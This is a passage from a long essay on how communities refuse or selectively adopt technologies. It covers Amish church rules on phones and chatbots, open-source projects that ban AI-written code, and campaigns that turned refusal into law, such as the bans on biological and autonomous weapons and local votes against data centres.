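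The people with the strongest objections will receive little of this money. Reddit and Tumblr have chosen to sell their users' posts to AI developers, and one of the queer artists worried about pictures left on a forgotten Tumblr blog from 2013.

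## Communities that decide together what to adopt

An artist who stops putting pictures online bears the burden alone, because other artists go on posting. A group that refuses together can share the burden, allow exceptions and look for substitutes. The Amish, a Christian group of Swiss and German descent who live mostly in the rural United States, have done this for more than a century. They dress plainly and travel by horse and buggy. They practise selective adoption, in which a community accepts a technology only in the forms, places and uses that its shared rules allow, though outsiders often suppose that they reject modern technology altogether.

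### How an Amish church decides

Each Amish church district makes its own rules, with no national body above it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) counts 3,285 districts in North America. The historian Steven Nolt's 2015 article *You hold the whole world in your hand* puts a typical district at 16 to 20 households, while Elizabethtown College gives 20 to 40. A district usually has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all of them men, but every baptised adult has a vote.

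Members of a district rarely write down their shared rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"). They review the rules together twice a year, before communion. According to the economist James Choy's *Religion and the Family* (2016), all members must agree on the rules, so in principle one member can hold up a change. The bishop cannot decide alone, but he sets the agenda. He can put off a question or overlook a new device that is quietly spreading.

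The burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change, and most reviews reaffirm old customs. Members have more freedom where custom sets no rule. For example, a district may keep its ban on telephones in the house without deciding how far away a shared one must be. Some members then test the limit for months or years. The practice may gradually become acceptable, or the district may ask them to stop. The district judges the practice after members have tried it, although nobody plans the trial or measures the results.

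The Amish judge a technology more by its effect on the community than by its efficiency. In a 2007 article summarised on the website Peaceful Societies, Jameson Wetmore of Arizona State University quotes a minister who explained that members ask how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church". Cars let young people leave for town and let the rich show off, whereas buggies look much alike and all travel at ten or twelve miles an hour. Wetmore also thinks that the Amish keep some old technologies because these set them apart from their neighbours.

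Nolt finds that the Amish worry most about devices that make people independent of one another. This explains why an Amish man may not own a car but may pay a neighbour to drive him, because a passenger has to ask for a ride while an owner can leave at any moment. A shopkeeper may likewise rent a building with electric lights and have none at home.

Districts also distinguish between home and workplace. Schools have the strictest limits, followed by homes, where families raise their children and take turns hosting Sunday worship. The rules are looser in barns and workshops, and looser still on distant building sites. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. One minister joked to Wetmore that nobody has worked out how to run a television on an air compressor. Inverters worry some churches more because they let the engine supply ordinary current, which could power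 a television.

### A century of telephones

In the early 1900s Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their telephones together. The church decided that telephone calls lacked the gestures, dress and silences that give meaning to a conversation in person. Calls were still useful, so groups of households put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their shops, but many kept limits that no competitor would accept. Some asked customers in their advertisements to call between 6:30 and 7:00 in the morning, when the owner would be standing by an outdoor phone.

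In the early 1990s Amish builders began using mobile phones because the housing developments where they worked had no landlines yet. The phones seemed to be a new version of something the churches already allowed, or "okay 2.0", as one man told Nolt. Even then, some members complained that a builder could take the phone indoors in the evening and leave it on. Alarm spread when phones gained cameras, text messages and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. The Amish already shunned the internet, which they associated with television and worldliness, and members could now carry it into the house on a phone.

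Supporters replied that the phones were business tools, which several subcontractors could share on a site. Critics, who included some business owners, thought internet access had made them something different. In 2014 Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman who had given up his own mobile phone to talk to their teenagers. He told them that making good choices as individuals was not enough, because people need one another's judgement to choose well. When someone uses a phone in private, others can't see those choices and help with them.

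By 2015, members of some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania had replaced their mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the mobile network. They can run it from a battery and take it to a building site, but it has no texting, video or internet access, and it is hard to hide. The districts accepted the risk that members could bring a cordless phone into the house more easily than a phone in a booth.

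In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the media scholar Lindsay Ems describes a similar device called the black-box phone, which builders carried in a plywood box and plugged into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. About a hundred crews left that settlement each day, and several ministers feared that private text messages would lead to affairs. They hoped that a phone the whole crew shared, with calls everyone could overhear, would make personal phones unnecessary.

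Other districts decided differently. By 2015, mobile phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for a decade. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York, one of the strictest groups, would not speak into a telephone and asked their neighbours to make calls for them.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

AI has reached the Amish mainly through their exceptions for business. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Erik German's article for New York Magazine, describes a visit to the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd is a minister who helped shape his church's rules, which bar smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access. His wife caught him using a chatbot to write her a Valentine, which she thought too eloquent to be his.

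His relatives use chatbots mostly for work, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Maggie Harrison Dupré quotes more of German's interviews. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in a metalworking company, said he would have to close it if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His 19-year-old cousin John said he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because it is out of reach when he is "vulnerable". For him, keeping chatbots at work and out of the home has the effect the churches intended.

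The rules about devices can still let AI in, however. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, 21, had to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer at hand, so he used his flip phone to call the number on which OpenAI lets callers talk to ChatGPT. His church had barred smartphones but allowed flip phones. He could have called the same number just as easily from a telephone in a booth.

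Strictly Orthodox (Haredi) Jews have the same problem. Many carry "kosher" phones that filter the internet or have no browser, but AI services that answer text messages can reach some of them. Louis Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the heads of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious schools met in Lakewood, New Jersey, on 4 January 2026. They planned a communal fast and considered how to block the texting services.

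They also objected to the technology itself. One rabbi feared that people who get used to agreeable chatbots would lose the ability to handle friction with one another. Another leader said that producing a commentary on scripture at the push of a button skips the effort that makes study holy. A total ban is unlikely. Haredi leaders who campaigned against the internet in 2012 first wanted to prohibit it but settled for filters, and many Haredi families now depend on online trade.

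Few Amish people have tried AI. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have used generative AI. By his estimates, fewer than 2,000 people in the settlement of about 40,000 have used it.

Amish objections to AI are hard to find in print, but this is poor evidence of approval, since the strictest groups are the least likely to write for websites. An Amish woman who commented on Amish America's article said she had never heard of anyone calling ChatGPT by phone. Some Mennonites, who share the Amish's religious origins but mostly use modern technology, have been more vocal. Anabaptist World's *Five things Friday roundup* (2026) asked what Christian liberation can mean "when a growing part of your mind is becoming beholden to something else".

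*Amish Integrity?* (2026), a post on the blog Ethics Alarms, called the Wengerds' church hypocritical for rejecting cars and televisions but accepting AI. But the church's members are trying to protect family and community life, not to avoid modern technology as such, and a television in the living room takes up a family's evening in a way that a chatbot in an office does not. The chatbot may still do harm. The Lancaster businessman's warning about private choices applies to chatbots at least as well as to smartphones, and the Valentine had already brought AI from the office into a marriage.

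### Do the rules hold the community together?

The Amish population grew by 32 per cent between 2017 and 2026, from about 318,000 to 421,200. Elizabethtown College attributes this to large families, with five or more children on average, and to the 85 per cent or more of children who join the church as adults. Large families matter most, because with five children per couple, each generation is about 2.1 times as big as the last if 85 per cent stay, and still 1.5 times as big if only 60 per cent do.

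Strict groups keep more of their children. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Damon Hickey, 2011) cites the percentages below, which are for Ohio in 2005, from research by Charles Hurst and David McConnell. The descriptions of the three groups follow Choy.

| Group | Limits on technology | Shunning of members who leave | Children who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | Strictest | Always, in principle | 97% |
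| Old Order | In between | Varies by district and case | 86% |
| New Order | Loosest | None for those who join a "Bible-believing" church | 60% |

Members may not eat with a shunned person or accept gifts from them. The group with the strictest technology rules is also the strictest about shunning, so the figures cannot show which of the two keeps children in the group.

Choy credits shunning with keeping people in the church. He traced children who were aged 8 to 16 in the Holmes County settlement in 1988 and found that about 15 per cent had left the church by 2010. The differences between the groups remained after he allowed for parents' wealth and occupation. Children of richer parents left less often, which he attributes to the threat of losing an inheritance. In his model, limits on technology and schooling lower members' wages and so make staying less attractive. The limits are meant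 to give grown children more time to care for their parents, while inheritance and shunning stop them from leaving.

The Lancaster Amish help separate the two explanations, because they allow more modern technology than the Andy Weaver group but shun just as strictly. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, cite interviews with 61 Lancaster women in 1962 and 1972, which found that fewer than 10 per cent of the women's children had left the Amish. This supports Choy's view, though the sample is small and the data are old.

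Greksa and Korbin's study covers the Geauga Amish settlement in north-east Ohio. About 30 per cent of those born there between 1928 and 1937 left the church, compared with only about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967. Meanwhile many men left farms for factories and building sites, where they worked with modern equipment and often with outsiders. The share of male heads of household who farmed fell from 31 per cent in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1993. Families whose fathers worked in factories or construction were no more likely than farming families to have a child leave the church. The Amish may therefore be right to worry more about technology at home than at work.

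Hickey lists several other reasons why young people stay. They leave school at about 14, speak a German dialect among themselves, and have a period of freedom before they choose whether to be baptised. The outside world has also become stranger to them, so leaving is a bigger step than it was. There is no group of Amish people with a full secondary education to compare them with. The technology rules probably help keep young people in the community by keeping Amish life distinct, but nobody has isolated their effect, and there is better evidence for the effect of shunning.

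The rules have not made the Amish poor. In 1988 the median value of the buildings that Choy's households owned was $60,729, almost the same as the $60,957 median for Ohio homes. Religion Watch's *Amish, Hasidic Jews wrestle with taming or disdaining Internet* (2017) mentions a reported 2,000 Amish businesses around Lancaster, some of them worth millions of dollars.

### Hidden phones and special products

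Ems repeatedly met members who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. Noah, a 57-year-old minister and entrepreneur, had a smartphone and a Facebook account, and thought that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems does not regard this as cheating, because members settle many questions by talking them over with family and church without changing the Ordnung.

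David Weaver-Zercher, a historian who reviewed her book in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, is less sure. He compares her view to claiming that his son respects his values because the son breaks the rules only in secret. Weaver-Zercher describes an unspoken agreement in which ministers preach against phones and the internet but seldom act, and business owners keep their use discreet. A phone in a pocket is easier to hide from a bishop than a car in the yard. In 2017 the psychologist Charles Jantzi asked whether social media might be a "fatal error" for the Amish. Weaver-Zercher expects the strictest groups to reject computers and smartphones, and the others to use them somewhat less than their neighbours do.

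The rules have also created demand for unusual products. In 2005 Allen Hoover, a Mennonite who travels by horse and buggy, made a computer called the Classic Word Processor. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound, photographs or games. A service called PcFreeMail lets a furniture maker receive customers' emails by fax. These products are slower than the usual ones, and some Amish users see the slowness as an advantage.

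The rules have changed almost nothing outside the community. The Amish make up about 0.1 per cent of the American population, and no large phone company removed the internet from its phones to win them as customers. This is not a failure by their own standards, because they do not ask other people to follow their rules. They have had more influence as an example. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman asks whether scholars and writers can have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from AI. His essay in Prospect shows why that is hard for one person. He realized he might come to rely on NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, and this made him deeply uncomfortable.

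### Refusal in universities and libraries

In late 2025, a group of French academics centred on Atécopol, a political ecology workshop in Toulouse, published a manifesto declaring conscientious objection to generative AI. The term usually refers to refusing military service. A conscientious objector asks to be excused from a duty that still binds everyone else, so the manifesto may protect its signatories but does not determine what their departments adopt.

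Teachers elsewhere have made similar declarations. In July 2025 Melanie Dusseau and Miriam Reynoldson published an open letter in which educators promised not to mark work or design courses with generative AI. A 2024 guide by three American writing scholars, *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, treats refusal as a range of deliberate choices that teachers can make in their own circumstances. The librarian Violet Fox made the case for refusal in a self-published booklet, *A Librarian Against AI*. Librarians also have a professional reason to object, since chatbots sometimes invent books and articles that readers then ask librarians to find.

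Many universities were instead expanding their use of AI. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. That June, Ohio State University said that every student, beginning with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own field. A teacher who keeps AI out of one course therefore has students who use it in others, and colleagues who don't have to justify using it. By contrast, an Amish member who gives up a phone knows that the neighbours have agreed to do the same.

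Some critics of refusal also appeal to conscience. The Bucknell teacher mentioned earlier brings AI into class out of duty to students who will need it, and Ian Wengerd feels responsible for 30 jobs. A shared ban may be hardest on people who write in a second language or whose disabilities make reading and typing slow. People who know a tool well are also better able to argue about its limits.

These arguments, like Ruina's objection to the boycott of missile-defence research, are stronger against a rule than against a personal refusal. People can also engage with a technology without accepting whatever a company sells. The builders who carried a telephone around in a plywood box, for example, had engaged with mobile phones closely enough to redesign one.

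### Open-source projects that bar AI code

Anyone may read, change and share the code of open-source software. The volunteers who maintain a project decide which contributions to accept, so they can make a rule that binds everyone who takes part. Several projects have barred code written by AI.

In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, barred contributions made with generative AI because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers only work on Gentoo itself. Users can still install programs that other people wrote with AI's help, much as the Amish may ride in cars but do not own them. The council said it could reconsider if a tool appeared that raised none of the three concerns.

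NetBSD, another operating system, adopted a rule the following month that presumes AI-written code to be tainted unless its core team approves it in writing. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, also began to decline such code in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work, and QEMU's developers thought the legal position of AI output was too unclear for anyone to certify this. Unlike Gentoo's rule, which is partly a matter of conscience, QEMU's is caution by the test in the first section, because clearer law would remove the objection.

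The programming language Zig's rule against AI-written contributions has the defence that sounds most Amish. Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation has argued that reviewers spend time on newcomers' code in the hope that the newcomers will become trusted regulars. If a model wrote the code, reviewing it teaches nobody, even when the code is good.

Project maintainers have the same trouble with enforcement as the bishops, because a reviewer often cannot tell that a model wrote a piece of code. A ban therefore depends on contributors' honesty and restricts only those who are honest. In October 2025, Fedora, another version of Linux, chose instead to allow AI assistance if contributors take responsibility for the result and disclose substantial help.

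Nobody seems to have measured whether the bans drove contributors away or improved the projects' code. The bans probably do little to slow the spread of AI in programming, since people who want to use it can work on other projects or continue a separate copy of the same one. Some projects have gone beyond banning AI-written code. In November 2025 Zig left GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, partly because of how its owner, Microsoft, was promoting AI there, and Gentoo began a similar move in 2026.

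### Can deliberation keep up?

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, and many districts were still debating them in 2015. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A district that reviews its Ordnung twice a year had about seven chances to discuss it by May 2026, and in that time the technology changed far more than telephones did in their first decades.

A slow procedure can still work if a technology is forbidden until members agree to adopt it, because they miss only its benefits while they wait. But Amish districts tolerate trials of things that no rule covers, and AI can reach members through telephones and internet connections that the districts have already approved. By the time a district discusses AI, some members may depend on it for their living.

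In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane argues that no community can judge each new AI product in turn. She is responding to a 2026 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV calls for careful discernment about AI. Lane agrees with him but thinks there are too many decisions and too little information, and that most people would eventually give up. She suggests deciding about whole categories first, and takes the Amish treatment of cars as a model. Because the churches had long ago ruled out owning and driving cars, they could take their time deciding when a member might ride in one. A school could likewise decide whether generative AI belongs in its classrooms at all, and then consider exceptions.

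NetBSD's presumption against AI code already works like this. But a rule about a category needs a clear boundary, and AI is harder to define than cars because it is now part of search engines and office software and can even be reached by phone. Zig's maintainers had to specify that their ban covers comments as well as code, including comments that a contributor has translated with a language model. They invite people to write in their own language instead and let readers translate it.

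## From refusal to law and lasting norms

A school that keeps generative AI out of its classrooms does not stop anyone else from using it, and most refusers have the same problem. When physicists pledged to take no money for missile defence, other laboratories took it. A law can also bind the people who would otherwise take a refuser's place, so many refusers hope their example will lead to legislation.

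The route from refusal to law has five steps. Influential people refuse to take part in a practice, which draws attention to it. Officials and the public take the refusers' warnings more seriously because they have given something up. The practice becomes shameful, so those who continue have to defend it or hide it. Meanwhile, the refusers offer a rule that a profession already follows and a government could copy. Finally, a government adopts the rule. Each step leaves evidence, but other causes can produce the same evidence.

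| Step | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Press coverage and official inquiries rise just after the refusal | An accident or scandal at the same time |
| Credibility | Officials consult the refusers or repeat their arguments | The refusers were already respected experts |
| Shame | Firms and governments hide the practice or stop defending it | Ordinary military or commercial secrecy |
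| Ready rule | The law's wording matches what refusers already did | Both copied an older rule |
| Adoption | Records of the decision give the pressure as a reason | The government already wanted to stop |

If each of the five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, a refusal would lead to a law about 3 per cent of the time. The real odds vary a great deal, but a refusal can fail at any step.

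### Biological weapons

During the Second World War the United States began a secret biological weapons programme. In 1950 the navy sprayed San Francisco from a ship with bacteria it believed were harmless, to see how many people a real attack would reach. The army also infected volunteers at Fort Detrick, its main biological laboratory, in Maryland. Most of these test subjects were conscientious objectors, Seventh-day Adventists who had refused on religious grounds to carry weapons.

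Some institutions did withdraw. In 1967, after protests by staff and students, the University of Pennsylvania gave up two military contracts for research on chemical and biological warfare. But historians usually credit a petition. In September 1966, 22 scientists led by two Harvard professors, the biologist Matthew Meselson and the biochemist John Edsall, began collecting signatures for a letter to President Johnson. Few people knew much about this kind of warfare. Kramer (1966), in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, introduced it to readers of Harvard's student newspaper as "the newest thing in military destruction".

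The letter asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use biological ones. Kramer reports in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* that more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed by the time four scientists took it to the White House in early 1967. The four chose to meet the president's science adviser and a senior arms-control official because Meselson thought a meeting with Johnson would be only symbolic. Johnson did not reply publicly, and the policy stayed the same. Most signers had no weapons work to give up, so they were asking their government to refuse something, which takes less personal sacrifice than refusing it oneself.

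Accidents drew the attention that the petition had not. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test killed thousands of sheep in Utah, and in February 1969 a television documentary about it alarmed members of Congress. Meselson testified to a Senate committee on 30 April 1969, the same day that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of both kinds of weapon. Growing pressure from Congress and the press probably prompted Laird's request, though Meselson's testimony can't have.

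Scientists had more influence on the review itself. Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and wrote papers for him. The president's scientific advisers argued that germs were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and so of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep the programme, but Laird withdrew their paper. At the final meeting on 18 November, only their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, defended the programme. Nixon told the meeting that "the public relations aspect is very important", and a week later he renounced biological weapons.

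Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) quotes former defence secretary Ashton Carter saying that Meselson was more responsible than anyone else in the world for the treaty that followed. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* also credits Meselson alone with Nixon's decision, a few months later, to give up toxins, the poisons that living things make. This is too generous, because the same scientists had petitioned against both biological and chemical weapons, and the Utah accident involved a chemical weapon, yet Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and promised only not to use it first. American forces kept spraying herbicides in Vietnam until 1971, and the United States agreed to give up chemical weapons only in a treaty of 1993. The main difference was that Nixon, whose speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em,"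 and nearly all of his advisers thought they could do without germ weapons.

But the scientists had helped create that low opinion of the weapons. Trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect animals over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs thought the weapons worth keeping. Meselson argued that if the weapons worked, they would mostly help poorer countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, so the United States should not show anyone how to make them. The scientists probably determined how soon and how completely Nixon gave up biological weapons. Without an argument that the country would lose little, they would likely have got no further than they did with chemical weapons.

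### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision gave diplomats a rule they could write into a treaty. Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the Americans and Soviets removed a ban on research and a system of inspections from the British draft.

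At the end of 1971, while negotiating, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Seven or eight of these were reserve factories that together could have begun making thousands of tonnes of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents.

Scientists had a large part in this decision too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Soviet biology lagged far behind the West, and that leading biologists chose to "play the military card" to get genetic engineering into their laboratories. Leitenberg names a small group of senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences among those who kept the programme going. Experts' influence with a government can therefore start a weapons programme as well as end one.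 After Nixon's announcement, American intelligence also used a double agent to keep telling the Soviets that a secret American programme continued, until officials stopped the deception in 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says this may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it made no difference.

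The treaty made biological weapons shameful enough that the Soviet Union lied about having them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found that explanation plausible, but a team he later led disproved it in findings published in 1994. After a Soviet laboratory director defected in 1989, American and British officials asked Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister about the programme as many as 15 times, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Three Russian military laboratories have never opened to outside inspectors, so nobody abroad knows whether the programme has ended.

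### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that later asked for the six-month pause in AI training, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that act beyond meaningful human control. Several thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter said that most AI researchers did not want to build AI weapons, and compared them with the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

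In July 2018 the institute went beyond that reluctance with a pledge, signed by about 160 organisations and 2,400 people, neither to take part in nor to support the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signers, who included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, also asked governments to pass laws against such weapons.

Nothing enforces the pledge. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that accompanied Google's removal of weapons from the list of things it would not build. Musk's xAI later accepted the Pentagon's demand that it allow any lawful use of its models. Neither decision shows that a signer has built a lethal autonomous weapon, but both companies gave up a promise or a limit that would have made building one harder. Other firms never signed, including the American company Anduril, which has sold autonomous drones to armed forces from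 early on.

The campaigners did get diplomats' attention. Governments had begun discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014, a year before the letter, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. By December 2024, 166 countries had voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, and three had voted against. The UN secretary-general had asked for a treaty by 2026.

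Governments reached the November 2026 deadline without a treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions under the convention require consensus among its 128 members (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). A clear majority arrived ready to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened over the conference's last night. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that governments would "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions, but Russia refused to accept either. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", the prohibitions had gone, and it was undecided whether the instrument would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026)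 regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Researchers made autonomous weapons embarrassing and offered a ready-made rule, but they could not persuade the governments that wanted the weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator picks a target, because jamming cuts the radio link. Generals who have seen this are unlikely to dismiss autonomous weapons as useless, as Nixon's advisers did with biological weapons. Blinding lasers were much easier to give up, since armies had other ways to disable a soldier. Autonomous weapons are also hard to define, because some missiles have chosen among targets for decades.

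Løvold thinks countries that want binding rules will now have to seek them elsewhere, as they did with landmines. After talks under the same convention produced only weak limits, Canada invited governments to a separate process, and 122 countries signed a ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the trade in landmines nearly stopped. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries that make most of them would start from a worse position than the landmine ban did, although it might still make other governments reluctant to buy them.

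### The votes against data centres

In the United States, voters have restricted data centres more readily than governments have restricted military uses of AI. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres, in ten states, on the ballot on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where a company had begun building a large data centre the year before.

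Ballots do not record voters' reasons, but according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Noise from cooling fans and generators is another common complaint. By the test in the first section, most of these complaints are not conscientious refusals of AI. They would mostly disappear if a developer built its own clean power supply, recycled its water and ran quietly. Many of the same people would presumably object to a noisy factory that raised their bills. Some also have a moral complaint, since it seems unfair that households should pay more so that a rich company can have power, but that would apply equally to a data centre that streamed films.

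Other opponents do object to AI itself. *The axis of US decline*, a newsletter commentary that deplores the opposition to data centres, argues that activists who distrust AI also resist the nuclear reactors that might power it. This may be true of national campaign groups, but it is weak evidence about a town's voters. Surveying the same voters about AI, their bills and the data centre would provide better evidence, as would comparing these votes with votes on warehouses and other large buildings.

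A mixed coalition can still pass a law, and local objections may achieve more than a moral campaign would have, because residents have an obvious right to a say. But a developer can offer a discount to people who voted because of their electricity bills, or it can build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue. The developer continued the project outside the city with a power contract from the local utility, and said it would switch to a cooling system that used far less water. The refusal changed how the project would be built and which authority would oversee it. Refusals by 40 towns will slow the industry noticeably only if suitable sites with enough electricity are scarce, because each refused site is then harder to replace.

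### How often have people given up a technology?

Single cases cannot show how often this route works, so a few researchers have tried to compare many. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then work out how much value people gave up and why. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed case studies and many plausible cases that the project has not investigated.

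Opposition to solar geoengineering has prevented most outdoor experiments. Ethics committees also rarely allow human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for covid came after several vaccines had been approved.

Nuclear power is the most informative case, because countries with access to the same reactors made different choices. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares four of them. After the 1973 oil crisis, France announced a vast building programme without public or parliamentary debate, and it now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident and had closed its four plants by 1990. In 2011, after the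 accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to start again. The Fukushima accident also led Germany to close its remaining plants, the last in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from avoided waste and accident risk was $0.2 billion.

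No law banned new nuclear plants in the United States, but reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because safety rules kept getting stricter, sometimes during construction. Local protests had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and groups that grew out of such protests campaigned nationally. Heninger does not know whether activists deliberately brought about the costly rules or regulators had no reason to want more plants.

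The comparison shows that politics can decide whether a country uses a technology. It shows less about refusal, because many German and Italian voters acted out of caution, fearing an accident close to home. It is also unclear how much the United States gave up. Heninger calculates that making a fifth of the country's electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year, assuming looser rules and a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour. He finds almost no direct saving compared with natural gas, which has replaced much of the coal. American utilities had also largely stopped ordering reactors by the mid-1970s, when growth in demand for electricity slowed.

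AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three cases. Shame works best when it backs up enforced rules. A drug company, for example, would lose its standing if it infected volunteers without permission. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful, so they lean towards refusal. Scientists have the most influence while a field is small. Climate scientists long avoided studying geoengineering, but after the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. The group mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted to pursue these technologies. Society might have gained a trillion dollars from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer could not have collected that money.

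### Paths untaken

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, covers many more cases in less depth. Maas lists atomic aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, a Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. He finds many reasons for giving up a technology, including cost, rivalry between officials and a belief that it would not work. Moral concern, treaties or public pressure seem to have decided only a few cases.

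Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember the weapons that governments built and mostly forget the ones they abandoned. Historians may also assume that a cancelled technology could never have worked, even though the people who cancelled it did not know that. This is a fair warning, but it is just as easy to give restraint too much credit. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur, an X-ray laser for missile defence, to worries about risk and treaty commitments. Excalibur also had serious technical problems, which its managers had hidden with exaggerated claims, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. When a cancellation has several causes, anyone compiling a list of cases has to choose one, and an interest in restraint can influence the choice.

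Both collections also began with technologies that people had given up. They therefore leave out the refusals that achieved nothing, such as most of the campaigns against factory machinery, and cannot be used to estimate how often refusal succeeds. A fair test would follow every organised refusal in some period, including the forgotten ones.

### Putting a number on protest

In 2023 an analysis that circulated among effective altruists tried to estimate how much protest had contributed to particular decisions. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, chose technologies whose makers had strong commercial or strategic motives, as AI companies do. "Protest" included public advocacy of any kind, so it is broader than refusal. The author spent only two to four hours on most cases. Some of the estimates were:

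| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard cancels its geoengineering flight, 2021 | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan turns towards arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany closes its nuclear plants, 2011–23 | 10–30 |
| United States bans ozone-damaging spray cans, 1970s | 5–25 |
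| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

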